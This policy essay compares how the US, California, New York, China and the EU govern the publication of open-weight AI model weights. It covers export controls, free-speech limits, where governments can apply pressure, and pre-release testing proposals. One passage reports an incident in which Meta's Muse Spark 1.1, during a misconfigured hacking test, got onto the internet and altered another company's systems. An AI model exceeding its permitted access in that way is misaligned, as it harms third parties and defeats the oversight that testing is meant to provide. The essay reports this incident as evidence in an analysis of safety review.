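The US government has never required developers to get permission before publishing weights. It came closest with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order also commissioned the NTIA report on open models. In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, but not to restrict the weights of the models then available. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

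That advice was reasonable for the models of 2024, and it left room for restrictions if the evidence changed. The evidence on hacking has since changed, but federal law still doesn't require anyone to test a model before publishing it. US export controls also don't cover published weights, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for frontier models and kept its guidelines private. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, and Cooley cites similar reports. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, against proposals to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation.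 He thinks the campaigners won more than they needed. He opposes banning open models but sees no reason to exempt them from safety checks.

His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. An outside testing company set up a hacking test of the closed version 1.1 incorrectly, so the model got onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, while planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the reports about the review are right, the government would check the closed model but not its open successor, even though only the closed one could be switched off afterward.

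Reviewing an open model is worthwhile even though users can remove its safeguards, because officials can test it without them while the developer still holds the only copy. This is a better answer to opponents who call review pointless than the one MacCarthy gives. He argues that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by distilling their answers into another model. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the developer of a closed model can watch for both.

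In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that would require developers to have the Department of Energy test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying such a system without taking part in the testing. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

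### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the most important American law on releasing frontier models. It covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

SB 53 clearly covers open weights, though it does not mention them as a separate category. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore send weights to outside testers without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

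Every covered developer must publish basic information about a new model when deploying it, including the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the plan, the company must explain how it assesses dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to deploy. The company must follow the plan and summarise the results of its assessments when it releases a model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

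SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding by requiring the company to follow its plan. But the company writes the plan, and the law does not require it to test the model with its refusals removed. A company could promise to test only the version it ships, do so, and then publish the weights.

SB 53 is stricter about baselines. A company assessing catastrophic risk can disregard information only if it is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The company can cite a textbook, for example, but not a rival's open model that gives the same answer. This stops developers from using each release to justify the next, at least for risks that come from information.

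The 10²⁶ threshold is very high. A model trained on 45 trillion tokens, as Inkling was, would need about 370 billion active parameters to reach it, nine times as many as Inkling uses. Many leading open models activate only a small part of their weights for each token, so they could have trillions of parameters and still fall below the threshold. The revenue test also has little to do with the danger of a release. If a start-up and a large company release equally capable models, both models are equally useful to an attacker, but only the large company has to publish a safety plan.

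New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have limited releases by forbidding large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

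The 2025 version also excluded accredited universities engaged in academic research. California has no such exclusion, and a large research university can take in more than $500 million a year. In practice, the compute threshold exempts most universities in both states, because few could afford a training run of that size.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order did not repeal the state laws, so developers have to comply with them unless a court or Congress blocks them.

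### China's draft export rules

China regulates AI services offered to its public more closely than it regulates the publication of weights. Under rules from 2023, companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't cover universities and companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. They have done little to limit open releases, because publishing weights for download is different from running a chatbot.

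Export law is now the more important route. China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that nobody may export the prohibited technologies and that exporting the restricted ones requires a licence. Companies can export any other technology freely but have to register the contract.

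On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology published notice 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). The ministries accepted comments until 15 November.

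The draft lists 14 of the 40 technologies as prohibited and the other 26 as restricted, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The prohibited list includes AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, while the restricted list includes AI-assisted searching for software vulnerabilities.

According to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, China's draft export rules would cover some models because of their training data, whatever their size. The draft would prohibit the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, the most sensitive class, and restrict the export of models trained on important data, the class below. The commentary also lists three numerical indicators in the draft: training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion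 parameters, and abilities that rank among the top ten in the world. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) describes the result as a restriction on exporting models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

Each indicator has a different weakness. Compute and parameter counts are easy to check, but a developer can stay below 2 trillion parameters by training a smaller model for longer. GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, is far below that threshold. A top-ten ranking keeps up with progress automatically, but a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming less dangerous. The ministries also promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense if the aim is to protect a technological lead, a traditional purpose of such lists, but not if the aim is safety.

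### How the draft treats open release

For open-weight models, the draft is much milder than the ban on AI exports that some early accounts described. MOFCOM excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open releases would need a licence if they involved a restricted technology, but Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's assurance that it would license them automatically, in most cases as soon as the company files. The ministry says it wants to encourage openness and sharing.

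The same answers cover other ways of selling a restricted model. A company could offer it to foreign customers through an app or an API without an export licence, since the weights would stay under its control. Installing it on a foreign customer's own computers would count as an export. The ministry would automatically license lower-risk exports, such as installation on a cloud that the Chinese company owns abroad.

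This arrangement is almost the reverse of one in which duties grow with a model's reach. A company may need an ordinary licence to give a restricted model to a single foreign bank, but can expect approval on filing if it releases the same weights to everyone. The draft makes more sense as industrial policy than as a safety rule. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports open weights because outside developers then improve Chinese models, domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware to those models, and Chinese agencies can run the models offline on secret data.

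An engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because few people have the hardware to run them at a scale that would threaten China. This is a fair point about the largest models, but people can rent hardware, and smaller versions often follow. The engineer's employer also benefits from the policy.

Since 16 October, an interim rule has required anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register with MOFCOM first. The rule applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. Registration covers licensing a Chinese technology for use abroad, as well as selling it or transferring control of it to a foreign owner. The exporter has to name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. A developer publishing free weights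 worldwide can't usefully provide most of these details.

Even so, the government appears to treat open release as an export that needs registration. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The account had an interest in calming fears of a ban, but its claim is easy to check because it named two companies. The report also suggests that officials are not applying the prohibition on malicious-code technology to every model that can write attack code, which would make some of the best Chinese open models hard to release.

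Registration gives the Chinese government advance notice of a release, which the United States does not require. Neither registration nor a licence granted on filing is a test of the model, but officials could still use the notice to stop a dangerous release, perhaps informally. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the Chinese government can block releases by legal or other means, and infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks a serious hacking threat to Chinese interests could change its mind, but doubts that fear of political dissent would.

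China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, currently offers guidance but creates no legal duties. Earlier versions already warned that flaws in a base model can pass to models built on it.

Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A Chinese developer of open weights would therefore have some reason to test before release even if the export licence is automatic.

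### What Chinese scholars propose

Some Chinese legal scholars want stricter limits than the ministries have drafted. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source technology into three tiers. Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file with the government. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed or be shared only within a tightly controlled group.

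Notice 48 resembles Chen's plan in having free, restricted and prohibited categories. They differ in the restricted category, where Chen would have frontier models assessed before release, while the ministries would approve them on filing. His version would be more useful for safety if the assessment covered what a model can do after fine-tuning. His top tier also allows limited release to vetted groups, which notice 48 does little to encourage.

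Huang Li, another legal scholar, proposes a list of models that developers would not be allowed to release openly. According to Cheung and Wang, the list would include any model whose published weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

Huang's list is right to include weapons, because delay does little to reduce that danger, but "could help" is too low a threshold. A general model that explains school chemistry could help slightly, so the rule should set a minimum level of added ability and specify the attacker. The part about vulnerabilities is too restrictive, because it would keep GLM-5.3, and probably many weaker models, from defenders as well as attackers.

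Neither proposal is law. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report from July that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models, so officials had at least considered stronger controls. The October draft suggests they have decided, for now, to keep open releases easy.

### One frontier release and one university release

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good test case for all three legal systems. Moonshot published its full weights in November 2026, and People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) calls it the largest open model by parameter count. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion parameters according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, so K3.1 Pro should be well above China's 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

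Estimating K3.1 Pro's training compute takes more guesswork. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 used about 3% of its parameters for each token. If K3.1 Pro has at least 2.8 trillion parameters, uses the same share and was trained on as many tokens as Inkling, its training took at least 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That minimum is more than twice the EU threshold but less than a quarter of California's. Extensive later training could raise the total considerably.

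For comparison, suppose a university trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, then posts the weights for free under a permissive licence. The table's entries for China assume that the university is in China.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | University model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can fine providers | Probably counts as posing systemic risk, so Moonshot must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report incidents | Probably no duties if the release is not commercial; otherwise a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
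| US federal law | No release duty | None; the voluntary review reportedly leaves out open weights | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None if training took less than 10²⁶ operations; above that, a public report, plus a safety plan if revenue exceeds $500 million | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California for covered releases | None |
| China's interim registration | In force since 16 October 2026 | Moonshot registers before release | None, unless the model uses a listed technology |
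| China's revised export catalogue | Draft | An export licence, which officials would normally grant on filing | No licence, unless the training data or technology is on the list |

Training the university's model on virology papers could make it much more dangerous but would change few of these entries. The European Commission could designate the model as posing systemic risk if the release counted as commercial, and Huang's proposed list might bar it. The model would still fall below the American thresholds because they measure the size of the training run and the developer's income.

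## Which duties can be enforced across borders and under free-speech law

A country can enforce its rules only against people and companies within its reach, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among them. If the United States required every developer to test a model before publishing it, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, could still publish from Beijing without testing, and Americans could download the file the same day. To influence such a developer, a government has to pressure a company it can reach, such as the platform that stores the file or the company that sells the chips. Any American rule also has to comply with the First Amendment's free-speech protections, which may cover the publication of weights.

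### Five places to apply pressure

| Where a government can act | What it can stop | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before publication | A first release, while the developer still holds the only copy | Developers in other countries; models already published |
| The download platform | Easy public access to a model and its derivatives | Saved copies, foreign platforms and direct sharing |
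| The cloud provider | Unsupervised use of models too large to run at home | People with their own hardware; clouds in other countries |
| The company that uses the model | Use in products and public services | Criminals and private users |
| The supply of chips | Some training of future models | Released weights and cheap fine-tuning |

Rules for developers do the most good, but each government can enforce them against only some developers. The United States can regulate Meta, and China can regulate Moonshot. The EU claims authority over any company that supplies a model there, but a fine has little effect on a developer with no assets or customers in Europe.

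American law also reaches Hugging Face, an American company, even when the person uploading a model is in China. But if a model were no longer available there, users could look for it on ModelScope, a similar platform that Alibaba runs from China.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. This is convincing for the largest models, which most people can run only on rented computers. A criminal group could turn to a country that doesn't require identity checks, but it would have to find a provider there with enough of the right hardware.

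Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five other countries. Chinese developers have allegedly trained models on computers abroad. According to The Express Tribune (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

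Ten days after Johnson's report, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported delays to leading Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and attributed them to both the chip rule and American companies' new defences against distillation. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic says its defences cut the reasoning text that others could extract by 90% to 99%. Because both measures are acting at once, it is too early to tell how much of the delay comes from the chip rule.

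Chip controls slow careful and careless developers alike, so they give nobody a reason to test a model before release. They could give developers that reason if export licences depended on the developer's conduct. For example, the United States could let a Chinese company rent American chips abroad on condition that it ran worst-case evaluations and published the results. Even then, the controls would do little to restrain people who modify released models, since a long fine-tuning attack may need only about $1,200 of computing.

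### Export law and published files

American export law already covers software and technical information that people send abroad electronically. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can require a licence depending on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. But the regulations exclude most software and technology that is public, including anything posted on a website where everyone can get it and share it without restriction.

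Regulators have made exceptions to this exclusion. Since 2020, for instance, the regulations have covered certain files for 3D-printing guns, even when someone posts them online. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, although the weights would be much harder to define than a gun part.

The department chose not to do this in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule limited exports of advanced chips and created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights needed no licence. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that this left most open-source AI development outside export controls.

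The department's stated reason was that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks of the open models then available. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. That is a good argument against trying to recall published copies, but not against acting before publication. The department's own reason was based on the models of early 2025, so it needs fresh evidence now that open models can break into current browsers.

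The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It did not replace the controls on weights. In June 2026 it restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated a foreigner's use of a model through an API as an export. This contradicted the department's advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which was still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

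Such a letter can quickly restrict an American company's closed model, but it would have little effect on a Chinese developer publishing from China. Nobody has tested whether the department could use one to stop an American developer from publishing weights. The developer could cite the exclusion for published software and raise a free-speech defence.

Just Security notes that requiring export licences for open models would also force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access without doing much about misuse inside the United States. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most plausible chokepoint for Chinese models.

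### Proposals to keep Chinese models out

In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the ban was meant to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead in AI. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) adds that officials had earlier considered a government warning about Chinese developers and an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability.

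Officials had also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In late July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said some listings seemed certain, but Zhou reports that none had followed by mid-October. Axios' source said a listing would effectively cut off American access to the companies' models. This is doubtful for published weights, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company rather than what they download from it.

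The measure that has gone furthest covers only the government's own computers, not private use. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that on 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' services built on them. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that third-party products will be hard to track.

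The department warned that DeepSeek's technology could identify users and send sensitive data to China. That concern is reasonable for an app that sends every question to DeepSeek, but weaker for weights that an agency runs on its own computers, because weights can't send data without other software. Such a model might still contain hidden flaws, but testing it would be a better way to find them than checking which country it came from.

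Congress has considered going further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop the federal government from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would apply similar restrictions to the Department of Defense, and names ten Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. Both were still proposals when Zhou described them in mid-October.

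Section 1651 also covers derivatives made by fine-tuning, distilling, quantizing or merging a restricted model. This would stop a contractor from renaming a Chinese model and selling it to the military. It could also cover some American models. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so the Department of Defense would have to decide whether Inkling was "substantially derived" from a Chinese model.

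A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how much it could help an attacker. A ban on Chinese models would leave equally capable American models available, and would deprive honest businesses of the Chinese models while criminals kept their copies. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for mandatory safety tests for all models, whatever their origin. That is the better approach for hacking and weapons risks, although the government may have good reasons to keep foreign apps away from its confidential data.

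A general ban would also face legal obstacles. The law that presidents usually use to impose economic sanctions does not let them block "informational materials" from abroad. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok's owner to sell it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, mainly because of concerns about data collection. That reasoning offers less support for banning weights that Americans run on their own machines.

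### Whether weights are speech

Moonshot probably could not rely on the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the amendment does not protect foreign organisations acting abroad. Hugging Face could still claim a right to publish Moonshot's weights, and American users a right to receive them. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it.

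Both claims depend on whether weights count as speech, which Vagle (2026) describes as unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that language models are a form of "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and limits no more speech than necessary.

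The opposing view is that a model is a tool. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Salib, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that a model's answers are not protected speech either, because they are not messages from a protected speaker. He adds that the First Amendment still partly protects tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

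The tool argument seems stronger for most commercial releases, because a person who opens a file of weights sees billions of numbers, and almost everyone who downloads one wants to run it. But some scientists study the numbers, and a researcher who publishes a small model to demonstrate a finding has a better claim to be communicating something. Rozenshtein denies only a general right to distribute weights, so his position allows that such a release could be protected.

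Courts faced a similar dispute in the 1990s, when the US government required export licences for strong encryption software. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book containing encryption code and a disk containing the same code. Officials let him export the book but not the disk, and in 1996 a federal district court upheld their decision.

In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program. It held that his source code was expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and courts could not effectively review their decisions. But the court said its ruling did not cover all software, and it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government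 then relaxed the rules, and the full court never ruled.

Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a website that posted a program for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech, but applied a more lenient First Amendment test because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

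The DVD case is probably the best guide to how courts would treat model weights. Even if weights are speech, a court could uphold a rule that restricts a model for its ability to build attacks on computers, because the rule targets the model's function. A rule would be much harder to defend if it restricted a model for the political opinions in its output, or if it let officials decide without clear standards, as in Bernstein's case.

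### Which duties are most likely to survive in court

Requiring government approval before release carries the greatest legal risk. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they describe restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights count as speech. This is sensible because the protections would also make the system fairer, and a court defeat could leave the country with no system.

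In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed period. To keep a film off the screen, a censor had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The Supreme Court has since held that licensing systems that do not depend on the content of speech need clear standards and court review, but not all of the *Freedman* protections.

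A licensing law for model weights could set measurable limits on dangerous capability and give the regulator 30 days to decide after receiving complete test results. The regulator would need a judge's approval to extend the delay, and the judge could hear the most sensitive evidence in private. If the regulator missed the deadline, automatic permission would protect the developer from official inaction, but it could allow a release that nobody can reverse. For the few models near a pandemic-level danger, the law could instead require a court hearing before the deadline, with a brief automatic hold until the judge rules.

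A duty to test is easier to defend because it doesn't forbid publication. But if the developer may release the model only after it passes the test, the duty becomes a form of prior approval. A legally safer version would require a worst-case evaluation and a report to the regulator some weeks before release, and leave it to the regulator to seek a court order if the results were alarming.

Requiring disclosure carries less legal risk than requiring prior approval, but it still carries some because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the amendment, and they call California an early test case. Courts are generally more lenient toward laws that require plain facts about a product than toward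 laws that require an opinion. A requirement to name the parent model and publish test scores should therefore be safer than a requirement to discuss a contested risk.

Security duties have the least to do with speech. Rules that require developers to encrypt unreleased weights or limit who can copy them resemble other rules for storing dangerous or valuable things. Liability for carelessness after a release also avoids the problem of prior approval, but a developer could still argue that the threat of large damages discourages protected publication.

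### Whether strict rules just move releases abroad

Critics argue that strict rules would change who releases models without reducing what people can download. An article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China, but would lead the rest of the world to build on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that broad controls may push companies toward countries with weaker rules, where governments know less about who receives a model.

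The strength of this objection depends on which developer a rule restrains. If a country delays a release, the public availability of that ability falls back by

*months gained = the smaller of the required delay and the time until someone outside the rule publishes an equal model*

Suppose the United States required a 12-month delay for models with dangerous hacking abilities. If an American company wanted to publish its best closed model, and Chinese open models were six months behind, the rule would delay public access to that level of ability by about six months. If Thinking Machines wanted to publish a model weaker than GLM-5.3, the delay would achieve nothing, because people could already download something better. Strict national rules are therefore much more useful for models ahead of everything already published than for models that are catching up.

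The calculation leaves out some ways one country can influence another's developers. A Chinese developer that wants foreign customers has a reason to meet foreign standards, and businesses that build on its models will ask for test results if their own regulators require them. Hosts can also display tested models more prominently. These pressures can influence a company that earns money abroad from hosting its models, but they have hardly any effect on one that publishes weights for prestige or earns its income at home.

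Governments can also pay for careful releases. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. Participation would be voluntary, which avoids most of the free-speech problem. A good, well-tested model might draw businesses away from less careful competitors, but not criminals, who have no reason to choose the model with better safeguards.

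### Prospects for an agreement with China

Only China can directly restrain the developers of most leading open models before they publish. Its government has some reason to do so. Webster notes that in a July 2026 speech President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. In August, Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance those aims. Uren had reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. The draft rules that followed in October would require licences for some open releases but grant them automatically.

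Washington and Beijing already have a channel for discussing the problem. In October, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue mechanism. In the same statement, the ministry condemned the ban on Chinese AI in U.S. federal agencies as discriminatory. If American safety rules apply only to Chinese companies, Beijing can easily dismiss them as attempts to hold back a competitor.

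Hedlin argues that an agreement would be easier if both countries published leading open-weight models, because each would then be accepting similar limits. He also suggests that the United States share methods for making open models safer, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. The comparison is encouraging because rivals cooperated on a danger to both. But better training methods might help the other side compete, whereas a nuclear plant's safety system gives it little advantage.

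Biological weapons are the most promising subject for a first agreement. A pandemic could spread to both countries wherever it began, and neither gains a commercial advantage from letting anonymous users design pathogens. Agreement on hacking is harder, because both governments use it for spying and may not want to reveal what their best models can do.

The two governments could agree on a worst-case test for biology and a level of danger above which neither would allow publication. Each could test its own developers' models, so neither would have to give the other unreleased weights. Anyone can download and test a published model, so cheating would be fairly easy to detect, but only after the release. An agreement would therefore need some way to check tests before release, such as having inspectors watch them run on the developer's own computers. Neither government is likely to accept such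 checks soon, but they could start by using the same test and exchanging results.

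## Combining capability, reach and ease of adaptation in one set of duties

Two governments that agreed on a test would still have to decide what a developer must do with the result. Under some proposals, governments would act only after someone misuses a model, while others would require the same test for every powerful model. One would reward companies for publishing weights, and two related frameworks would widen access gradually. Each proposal works well for some releases and badly for others.

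### Acting only against misuse

The industry letter of July 2026, which Microsoft hosts, comes closest to proposing no duties on release, although it does not reject every duty. Its signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to demonstrable harms. They mostly ask government for support, such as computing power for start-ups and researchers, and shared datasets and evaluation tools.

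*Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), an opinion piece by Burak Oktenli in the Washington Examiner, defends leaving open weights out of the voluntary federal review, which lets the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer's trusted partners get it. Oktenli argues that a test of an open model could be out of date within days, because people would alter the model while still trusting the government's approval. He would examine systems in use instead, since a stored file does nothing until somebody connects it to passwords, tools and live networks. Another opinion piece in the same newspaper favours openness about serious security incidents and public money for security research. It opposes requiring federal permission to publish and imposing indefinite liability for what strangers build.

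The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* applies similar reasoning to weapons of mass destruction. Making one requires practical skill, a laboratory, equipment and suppliers willing to sell the materials, and governments can guard all of these whether or not a model's weights are released. Closed models can also supply much of the same text as open ones.

This approach places no burden on harmless releases, and it suits crimes such as fraud, which are frequent, limited and sometimes traceable. It fails if the first demonstrated harm is a pandemic. Oktenli is right that a company's own AI agents need testing where they run, but a criminal group will not submit its system for inspection. His point about outdated tests is also much weaker when testers first modify the model as a malicious actor would.

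### The same tests for open and closed models

Amodei's reply for Anthropic proposes three measures. The United States would keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and would act against industrial-scale distillation. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, would have to be tested before release for hacking, biological and alignment risks, where alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian state will build stronger AI than America's and use it for conquest or repression, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. The tests address misuse and poor alignment. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

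The best argument for this design is that nobody has to decide beforehand whether openness is dangerous, because testing would determine that case by case. The design also has support on both sides of the dispute over the letter. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after news coverage had focused on their absence. OpenAI nevertheless wants safety requirements for the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems, as long as these do not become "open-weights policy by another name".

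The design's strictness would depend partly on what the testers examine. If they count a closed model's filters but not an open model's, a fair test could give different results for two models with identical weights.

Amodei also does not say in his reply what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban it and enforce the ban through download platforms and cloud companies. He accepts that some criminals would still find the model, but argues that a ban would drive it underground, where ordinary users would not look. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes a mandatory review in which independent evaluators decide whether a new frontier model is safe to release.

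A compulsory test can be much weaker than that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. Developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline, so the rule depends on the agency having enough staff to finish on time. A late result may be tolerable for a closed model, but it is nearly useless for an open one once the weights are public.

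### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. According to Just Security, company lawyers are therefore reluctant to let technical staff contact staff at rival companies about security problems. The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from penalties when they meet set conditions.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that, in return for the protection, laboratories be required to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so businesses cannot plan around them and often build on Chinese models instead. Regular releases would also let many hosts offer the same American model, and competition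 between them would push its price toward the cost of computing.

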